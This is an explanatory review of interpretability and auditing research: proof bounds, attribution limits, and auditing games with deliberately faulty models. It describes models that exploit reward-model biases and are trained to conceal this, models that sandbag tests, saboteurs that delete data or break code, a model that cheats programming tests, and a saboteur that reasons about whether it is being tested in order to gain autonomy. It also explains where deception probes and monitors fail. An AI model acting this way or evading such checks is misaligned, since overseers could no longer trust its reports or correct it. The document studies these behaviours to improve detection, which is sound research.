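In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved a bound on the gap between GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the sparse autoencoders used to explain it. The bound covers a region containing every version of a sentence with synonyms swapped in. Retraining one autoencoder to tighten the bound cut it by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive the rewording. This is partly because changing one word to a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-word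 prediction 21% of the time. Their verification tools cannot yet handle the full model, so they treated each layer separately.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their work, is trying to make such estimates by reasoning from a network's structure about how often it behaves in a given way. It aims to be at least as accurate as random testing that uses the same amount of computation.

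The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how understanding a network's structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a rare risk. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But this estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be a trillion times higher.

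Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for one class of networks. An MLP is a plain network without attention. Their method starts from the means, variances and correlations of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes them, adding higher-order statistics when it needs more precision. For a network with *n* neurons per layer, it reaches an average squared error of order ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε², while sampling needs *n*²/ε². The theorem assumes:

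- random, untrained weights, drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/*n*;
- normally distributed inputs;
- a fixed number of layers, with *n* growing large;
- polynomial activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers;
- a tolerance ε² that shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*², but no faster than some power of 1/*n*.

In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and a standard activation function, the method was sometimes as accurate as sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did particularly well on rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/*N* to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as running *N* samples.

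The theorem bounds the average error across random networks, not the error on any particular one. Random networks have also learned nothing, whereas training can make specific higher-order patterns important, and the method would miss those patterns unless something else identified them. Even the tiny trained networks in the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* are hard to analyze. For a network with ten parameters that finds the second-largest of two numbers, the center's researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand a network with 32 parameters but not one with 432, and would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on that network. There has been some progress on larger trained models. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive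 sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers.

*Competing with sampling* allows the explanations behind these estimates to be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use them. The algorithm does not need to verify the explanations, because a companion to the training process is meant to produce them. This may suit a developer examining its own model, but an outsider would have to trust whoever supplied the explanations.

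### Questions that attribution scores cannot settle

Attribution methods such as SHAP, which score each input's contribution to an output, are much easier to apply to large models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these scores can be useless for predicting what happens when an input changes. The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and another common method, Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a reference set of cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

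Suppose a loan model with income as its only input gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, against an average of 40% over the baseline. Completeness then fixes the score for income at the difference, 20 percentage points. A slightly higher income could raise this applicant's chance in one such model and lower it in another. Both models give the same score, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help. Linearity extends the construction to models with many inputs.

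The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously beyond the small range in question, and the baseline includes cases from outside that range. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the applicant with a simple function, made of two linear pieces, everywhere else. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the score can beat random guessing in the worst case. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model in which more income helps, it is right at most 10% of the time for some model in which more income hurts.

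Because trained networks might not be worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on local changes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

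These results show that a score near zero does not prove that a model ignores an input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this inference about eligibility criteria. Likewise, a lender could not clear itself by showing that the school default rate has a SHAP score near zero. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a machine-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

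The 2022 theorem does not cover probes, steering, linear models (where SHAP works), or derivatives when the question concerns a small enough change. An investigator can also test for sensitivity by changing the input and rerunning the model. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too steeply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This method requires access only to the model's outputs, so it is a better option for many outsiders than asking the developer for scores.

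### Many explanations of one network

Mechanistic explanations have to pass stricter tests, but more than one explanation may pass them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this by training networks small enough to check every candidate explanation built from logic gates. Their result comes from counting explanations in these networks, so it is not a general theorem. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

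The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, 536 interpretations were consistent with each circuit's activations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Some of these explanations differ only in where in the network they place the same algorithm, but others propose different algorithms.

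XOR has only four possible inputs, so a more complex behaviour might rule out more candidates. The number of candidates fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several tasks, but it rose steeply with network size. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in real language models and found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

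In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the choice of analysis settings could change the explanation a developer files with a regulator. Mahale ran 15,840 analyses of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", using different settings that all came from published work. Mahale then converted the resulting circuits into standard statements. This worked for 7,561 analyses, and 73.2% of pairs of these statements disagreed. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size. A developer could therefore choose the most convenient explanation without breaking any accepted rule of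 method. However, Mahale studied only one small model and one task, and found the circuits more stable than random ones of the same size.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control behaviour. They also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a reason for every component an explanation leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that comparing explanations at all means accepting some non-uniqueness, because explanations depend on a chosen level of detail. Without a fixed level, two explanations would count as equivalent whenever the networks they explain behaved alike.

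How much it matters whether an explanation is unique depends on the claim. A compact proof doesn't require a unique explanation, since any that yields a valid bound of 95% will do. Steering results don't depend on uniqueness either. But a lender can't show that its model ignores race by presenting a circuit that reproduces the model's decisions without using race. Another circuit that uses race might reproduce them equally well, and the full network contains both.

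### Whether the formula captures the property

All the positive results depend on having one formula for the property being proved and another for the range of inputs. For a network that finds the largest of four numbers, the property formula covers everything anyone wants from the network. Wu and colleagues mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as other areas where such formulas can be written. Nobody has a comparable formula for "does not deceive its users", or for everything users might type.

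To get around this, *Competing with sampling* proposes using a second AI system as a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or not. Researchers could then estimate how often the detector would raise an alarm. But even a perfect estimate would measure only the detector's alarms, and the Center acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. The alarm rate could then be almost zero while the model regularly deceived users. The Center believes its research can address this too, but treats it as a separate problem.

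A loan model is easier to specify, but the choice of formula still matters. A lender might prove that changing an applicant's recorded race never changes the decision. This is trivially true if race is not an input, even if the model relies heavily on the school default rate. A stricter formula could require equal approval rates across racial groups, either for all applicants or only for those who would repay. These two requirements can conflict when repayment rates differ between groups, and nobody can prove which one counts as fair. A regulator can challenge the lender's choice of formula without understanding the proof.

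## Experiments on models with a planted fault

Nobody can write "does not deceive its users" as a formula, but researchers can train a model to deceive in one known way and see whether an investigator discovers it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice that biologists breed to have a particular disease. In an *auditing game*, one group plants a fault and a second group, which isn't told what the fault is, investigates the model with whatever tools the rules allow. The first group can then check the second group's report against the fault it planted.

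An investigator who finds nothing wrong with a commercial model can't tell whether the model has no fault or the investigation missed it. When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know that an investigator who doesn't find it has missed it. But a planted fault is artificial, and a real one may be easier or harder to find.

### False cues in image classifiers

Researchers used this design on image classifiers before they used it on chatbots. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers to rely on a cue unrelated to the task. One classifier estimated bone age from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images from one age group, children before puberty, so that the classifier could score well just by detecting the tag. For other classifiers,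 the false cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm each fault, the researchers added the cue to images that the classifier had put in other groups. They counted the classifier as faulty if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the group associated with the cue.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, saliency maps and similar attribution methods usually highlighted it. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag for classifiers that ignored it. On images without the tag, the faulty classifiers' maps showed no clear sign of a problem. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew to look for it.

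The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible false cues. Without the warning, the faulty classifier's median rating was 3 among people who saw explanations of any kind and 4 among those who saw none. The explanations made people slightly more doubtful, but not enough to reject it. With the warning, the median fell to 2 only among people using TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes a different measure, concludes more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. But a method that works mainly for people who already suspect the fault is of limited use before release, when nobody knows what the fault might be.

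### A chatbot with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game that several later experiments have reused. According to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the planted fault concerned the *reward model*, a second AI system that scores a chatbot's answers during training and is meant to imitate human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot could learn to exploit these mistakes instead of being helpful.

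The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. In one, reward models give high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate, even for an omelette. In another, they give lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictitious study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed all 52. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of them in its answers.

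The model went on to exploit the other five, along with new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. This is good evidence that the model had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it had learned reward models favour, and not just 47 separate habits. At first the model readily admitted to this tendency, so the researchers trained it not to, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

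Four teams investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. After some open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to find the cause and other behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to trace the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 biases.

Three of the four teams succeeded, by finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the list of biases or ask the model for everything it had learned about the subject. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. Anthropic calls access to the data crucial, which is plausible, but only one team lacked it, and the teams' access to the model also varied.

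The best-performing team needed only 90 minutes and one researcher, who used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one for biases in reward models. The training passages that activated this feature most strongly discussed those biases.

The researchers could have found the incriminating documents without looking inside the model, although this method at first seemed to extract information that the model would not reveal. When they entered the same sentence into a semantic search engine, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, it found the documents equally well, because both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems that misbehave.

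The SAE did better in a second comparison, where it could link a behaviour to its cause and the search engine could not. A search for text resembling the chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model bias. The researchers switched those features on and off and established that the features were causing the model to add chocolate. However, the researchers already knew the cause. A team starting from the recipe would have had to pick out the right features from those about cooking.

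Several other techniques needed no access to the model's internals. Asked to rate its own traits, the model gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When a team started the model's answer with text imitating private notes, the model sometimes wrote that it was taking care not to mention reward models. It also revealed more when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, because the researchers had trained it to conceal its objective only in the assistant role.

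Even if the four teams were a random sample of investigators, three successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true success rate. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance and says the work does not settle whether interpretability helps in real audits.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which studied models that deliberately did badly on tests. They had ten models but only one team of investigators, so they could not estimate detection rates. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising only in later analysis, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming. The researchers do not consider this strong evidence that the tools would have worked in the game itself.

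### Automated investigators

People can't play the same game twice, because after the first time they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore replaced the human teams with language model agents, which can start afresh each time. Their investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game of Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be somewhat high because the researchers had used this game to develop the agent.

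Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to success. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this depended on the SAE's training data. Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. An SAE learns features for concepts that appear often in its training data. The successful SAE may therefore have worked largely as an index to the documents, and an outside auditor without the documents could not have built it.

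Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage in 2026. They used the same faulty model but trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, on generic text. The NLA began as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights still contained traces of the invented study. This is fair, since anyone with the weights of a commercial model could make such a copy.

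An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with various combinations of tools. It succeeded if its report established that the model had learned about reward-model biases as a known phenomenon, for instance by naming the Oxford study. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and applied the NLA to the answer. The NLA's text described the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases.

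Agents using the NLA could find the cause without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the data. The SAE did not reliably help in either case. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

The NLA added nothing where simple search was good enough. Some agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. They even did better than agents with access to all the data, which treated the later stages as the likely source of the fault and mostly searched there.

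Three details make the result for the NLA less impressive than it first appears:

- The researchers read the layer where earlier work on this same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor with an unknown fault to find would have to try several layers.
- They extended the grading rules of Bricken and colleagues to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. They had a good reason, because the old rules undervalued such evidence, and they checked the new ones by hand on 22 reports. But the change probably helped the NLA.
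- The NLA helped agents explain the quirks they found, but did not significantly increase how many they found.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

All these results concern a single faulty model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The 14 planted behaviours include flattery, invented citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it.

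The researchers also trained every model not to reveal its behaviour, again in two ways. The weaker method trained the model on evasive answers, and the stronger method also penalised confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before this step, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations to about 9%. The stronger method lowered these rates to about 2% and 1%.

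An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour.

The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. In *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message, and in *text completion* it continues a text outside the chat format. These tools worked well only when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for them.

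| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

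The tools that used the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and received the weaker concealment training. There, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, while text completion with a helper reached 86.6%. On models that received the stronger concealment training, the internal tools made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and received the stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

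The averages combine some very different results for individual behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one of the easier versions, the agent identified this in one of 16 attempts by chat alone, eight with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations. Prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent identify this behaviour. User sampling helped because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users.

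This study compared particular tools, so it does not settle how useful access to internals is in general. Sheshadri and colleagues applied the SAE and the activation oracle only to activations from 50 generic prompts, which may contain no trace of a behaviour that appears only when someone mentions Anthropic. They also acknowledge that further work on the tools would probably improve the agent's results.

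Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool on its own by applying it to a model and having a language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to raise the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, they never tried it. Misleading output also distracted them. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads. Finally, agents sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis even when they had the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that merely returned the tests' expected answers. The SAE showed features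 for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating.

The gap matters because many studies of interpretability tools only test whether the tool's output contains the right information. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. A stronger agent might well follow up the programming features, but it could not recover information that the tool missed.

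### Anthropic's tests of its own audits

Anthropic relies on experiments of this kind when it argues that its models are safe to release. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes four exercises that tested parts of the company's auditing process on deliberately faulty models. The report concludes that Anthropic's methods catch "at least the large majority" of the concerning behaviours studied, at least in models weaker than Opus 4.6.

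The first exercise is the game of Marks and colleagues. In the second, an automated agent found seven of ten quirks in versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model was told in its prompt to behave oddly and had received no special training. One of the three quirks the agent missed is relevant to sabotage, because the model was quietly underperforming on research in a way that could pass for ordinary weakness. Anthropic says the agent found the quirks with no human participation, but Bricken and colleagues, who built it, note that a person must review the many potentially concerning transcripts it produces.

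The third exercise used four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic had made subtly misaligned using realistic variants of its normal training. An automated audit rated all four as worse than comparable models without the fault. A person who briefly reviewed the models found deception serious enough to trigger a major investigation. The reviewer also found milder problems in the comparison models, which Anthropic attributes to how it trained them.

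Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report the fourth experiment in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who normally works on Anthropic's release audits then had two hours to classify all five.

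The researcher got all five right, which would happen by chance one time in 32. The agent's summary and average scores exposed just one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged almost all of the incriminating conversations from the other two, but these were lost among many milder problems when it combined the results. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The task was harder than usual in one respect, because even the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues report that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs on its own if they had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

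These exercises support Anthropic's behavioural audits more than its use of interpretability. The automated audits in the last three exercises judged models by their outputs, so finding seven of the ten quirks is not evidence that inspecting internals works. Only the first exercise used a model that Anthropic had extensively trained to hide its fault.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

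Investigators in these games usually know that there is something to find. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't know this, and also needs to know how often an audit flags a sound model. AuditBench can't be used to measure this false-alarm rate because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent submits ten guesses whatever it finds. Treutlein and colleagues included only two sound models. With no false alarms in two cases and three detections in three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78% and the detection rate as low as 37%, each at 95% confidence.

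Planted faults may also be easier to find because researchers usually plant them by briefly training a finished model on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that such training alters a small and readable part of a model's activations. An agent could identify the subject of the training much more accurately by comparing activations from before and after it than by questioning the model. A fault that develops gradually over all of training may leave no such trace, and there may be no earlier version of the model without the fault to use for comparison.

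Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training methods to avoid depending on one kind of trace. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type best resembles a future commercial model, so the researchers recommend testing tools on many types. The advice is sensible, but they made all four types in AuditBench by briefly training the same model further. The faults in the Sonnet 4 variants from Anthropic's third exercise are probably closer to real ones, because those variants came from realistic versions of the full training process.

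Some planted faults could instead be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers train the models to hide them. Anthropic reports that it needed heavy-handed training to create the hidden objective in the original game, and then intensive further training to stop the model from confessing. Models it had trained to lie about certain subjects admitted lying when pressed. Anthropic considers this some evidence that small changes to its normal training are unlikely to produce a well-hidden objective by accident. But most of this work used models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4, and a more capable model might learn to conceal an objective with much less training.

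Another complication is that several of these experiments relied heavily on the training data. Anthropic accepts that a real fault may not come with a small set of documents that explains it. The NLA experiment is the best answer so far, since the agents needed no access to the documents. But the faulty model had still learned a plain-English description of its own fault, which gave the NLA something to put into words. A tendency that no document described could be harder to read. Some real faults do have an identifiable source in the data, however. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced this to badly formed training examples.

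The automated investigators also differ from human auditors. Bricken and colleagues observe that their agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not, so a tool that fails to help an agent might still help a person. A tool might also help an agent but not a person, because an agent can read far more output.

Treutlein and colleagues want to test harder cases next, including models that underperform subtly, hide their intentions or recognise an audit. One of their saboteur models already came close to recognising one. When asked to release another AI model without authorisation, it considered whether the request was a test, reasoned that refusing might earn it more autonomy for real sabotage later, and refused. The refusal alone would have looked like good behaviour, but the auditor could also read the model's written reasoning.

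## How accurate internal detectors are

Auditing games involve only a few models, so they give very rough estimates of how often an investigation misses a fault or flags a sound model. Researchers can measure both error rates much more precisely for a detector that scores individual responses, such as a probe. They run the detector on responses already labelled deceptive or honest and compare its scores with the labels.

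A detector's *detection rate* is the share of deceptive responses it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest responses it flags. Both rates depend on the score threshold for flagging a response, so many studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

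A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive responses when false alarms are kept rare. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive responses follow two bell curves of equal width. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 then catches 56% of deceptive responses. One with an AUROC of 0.999 catches 98%, and one with an AUROC of 0.69 catches about 5%.

### Probes for deceptive answers

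Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a deception probe in 2025 that later studies use as their starting point. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researcher tells a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then inserts the same factual statement as its answer in both cases and records the activations. The researcher leaves out the last five tokens so that the recording stops before it is clear whether the statement is true. Because the answers are identical, the probe can tell the two cases apart only by something the instruction changed, which researchers hope is an intention to deceive.

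The probe learned only from simple facts, yet it reached AUROCs above 0.96 on responses very different from its training data, in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. However, it also flagged some completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same design on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, using ten datasets covering different kinds of deception. They also trained specialised probes using instructions about particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The table gives AUROCs for five of the datasets and the average across all ten.

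| Kind of deception | Standard probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying when told to | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Standing by an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

On known facts, the standard probe did worse than guessing, because it scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies more often than not. The figures for specialised probes are upper limits, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. When they chose a single probe in advance for all ten datasets, it averaged 0.721.

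The activations did contain the information, because probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and match the probe to it. This is sensible advice for a developer with a specific concern, such as underperformance on tests, but it doesn't help one who wants to know whether a model deceives people in a way nobody has thought of.

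Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied why probes transfer poorly. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations in role-play scenarios and tested it on other kinds of deception. It scored 0.706 on reports that might hide insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance, while probes trained on those kinds of data reached 0.936 and 0.869. They then split the activations into 100 directions and searched for the ones that transferred best. With about 15 directions, a probe trained only on role-play nearly matched the probes trained on the target data, which shows that a better solution was available than the one the original probe learned.

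That search used labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer often wouldn't have. In place of the examples, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each direction and judge whether it looked general. This raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 for insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for underperformance.

Even perfect accuracy on new subjects can be misleading. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe that was trained on a small model's lies about geography and then separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. But each subject had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template, and that a stricter test would use a different form of deception.

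### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

A probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones. Researchers hoped SAEs would make better detectors, because a classifier that relies on a few nameable features has less opportunity to learn the quirks of its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with detectors meant to recognise when a user of Gemma 2 9B wanted help with something harmful.

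The detectors' training set contained about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text added to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a harmful text contained. A further 3,850 test prompts came from other sources and included jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training set.

An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on new kinds of prompts. No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features worked well on unseen prompts of the same kind as the training examples but noticeably less well on new kinds, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

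This is partly because an SAE only approximates the activations. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, its score on the new prompts fell by 0.04–0.05. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that an SAE may represent accidental cues as readily as real ones.

The SAE was useful for cleaning the data. In an early version of the dataset, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The team removed such cues before its comparison. The cleaner data helped the linear probe too, so the result somewhat understates what the SAE contributed.

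Marks, who led the auditing game with the hidden objective, disputes that the experiment shows much about SAEs. Marks argues that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce detectors that transfer better, because transfer depends on whether classifiers using only a few concepts generalise well. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Nanda had changed his mind partly because SAEs had also failed at other tasks, such as making models forget information.

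Marks adds that a linear probe used only as a classifier should not count as interpretability, because nobody examines the direction it has found. Such a probe can help a developer block harmful requests, but it doesn't show an outsider why it flagged a particular request.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues report a result similar to DeepMind's. SAE-based probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they call these results substantially more negative than those they had published a few months earlier.

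Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* replies that such evaluations may underrate SAEs by using high-quality labels and data that hardly changes between training and testing. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, but its point about labels has some support, because Kantamneni and colleagues found an advantage for SAEs when many labels were wrong. Its point about data does not apply to DeepMind's test, which deliberately used new kinds of prompts.

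### Reading activations and reading text

Developers can also look for misuse with a *text monitor*, a second language model that reads the conversation. Text monitors tend to handle unfamiliar inputs better than probes, but a capable one can double the cost of running the service. A probe adds very little to that cost because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with text monitors on requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as monitors running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Earlier designs had done badly on long inputs. A probe that averages its scores over a whole document can miss one harmful passage, so the researchers used designs that respond to the highest-scoring token or short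 stretch of text. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on Beam, a model from their employer, Reflection AI. The probe reads Beam's activations at every token and keeps a running summary of the conversation. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor running on the model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

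The comparison probably overstates the probe's accuracy. A language model supplied the labels, and the probe trained on over a million labelled passages, so it could learn the labelling model's conventions as well as what is harmful. The labelling model also left passages unlabelled when it was unsure, and those are likely to be the hardest. In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but a replay cannot show how attackers would respond to the probe. Detectors can also lose their value if developers train models against them.

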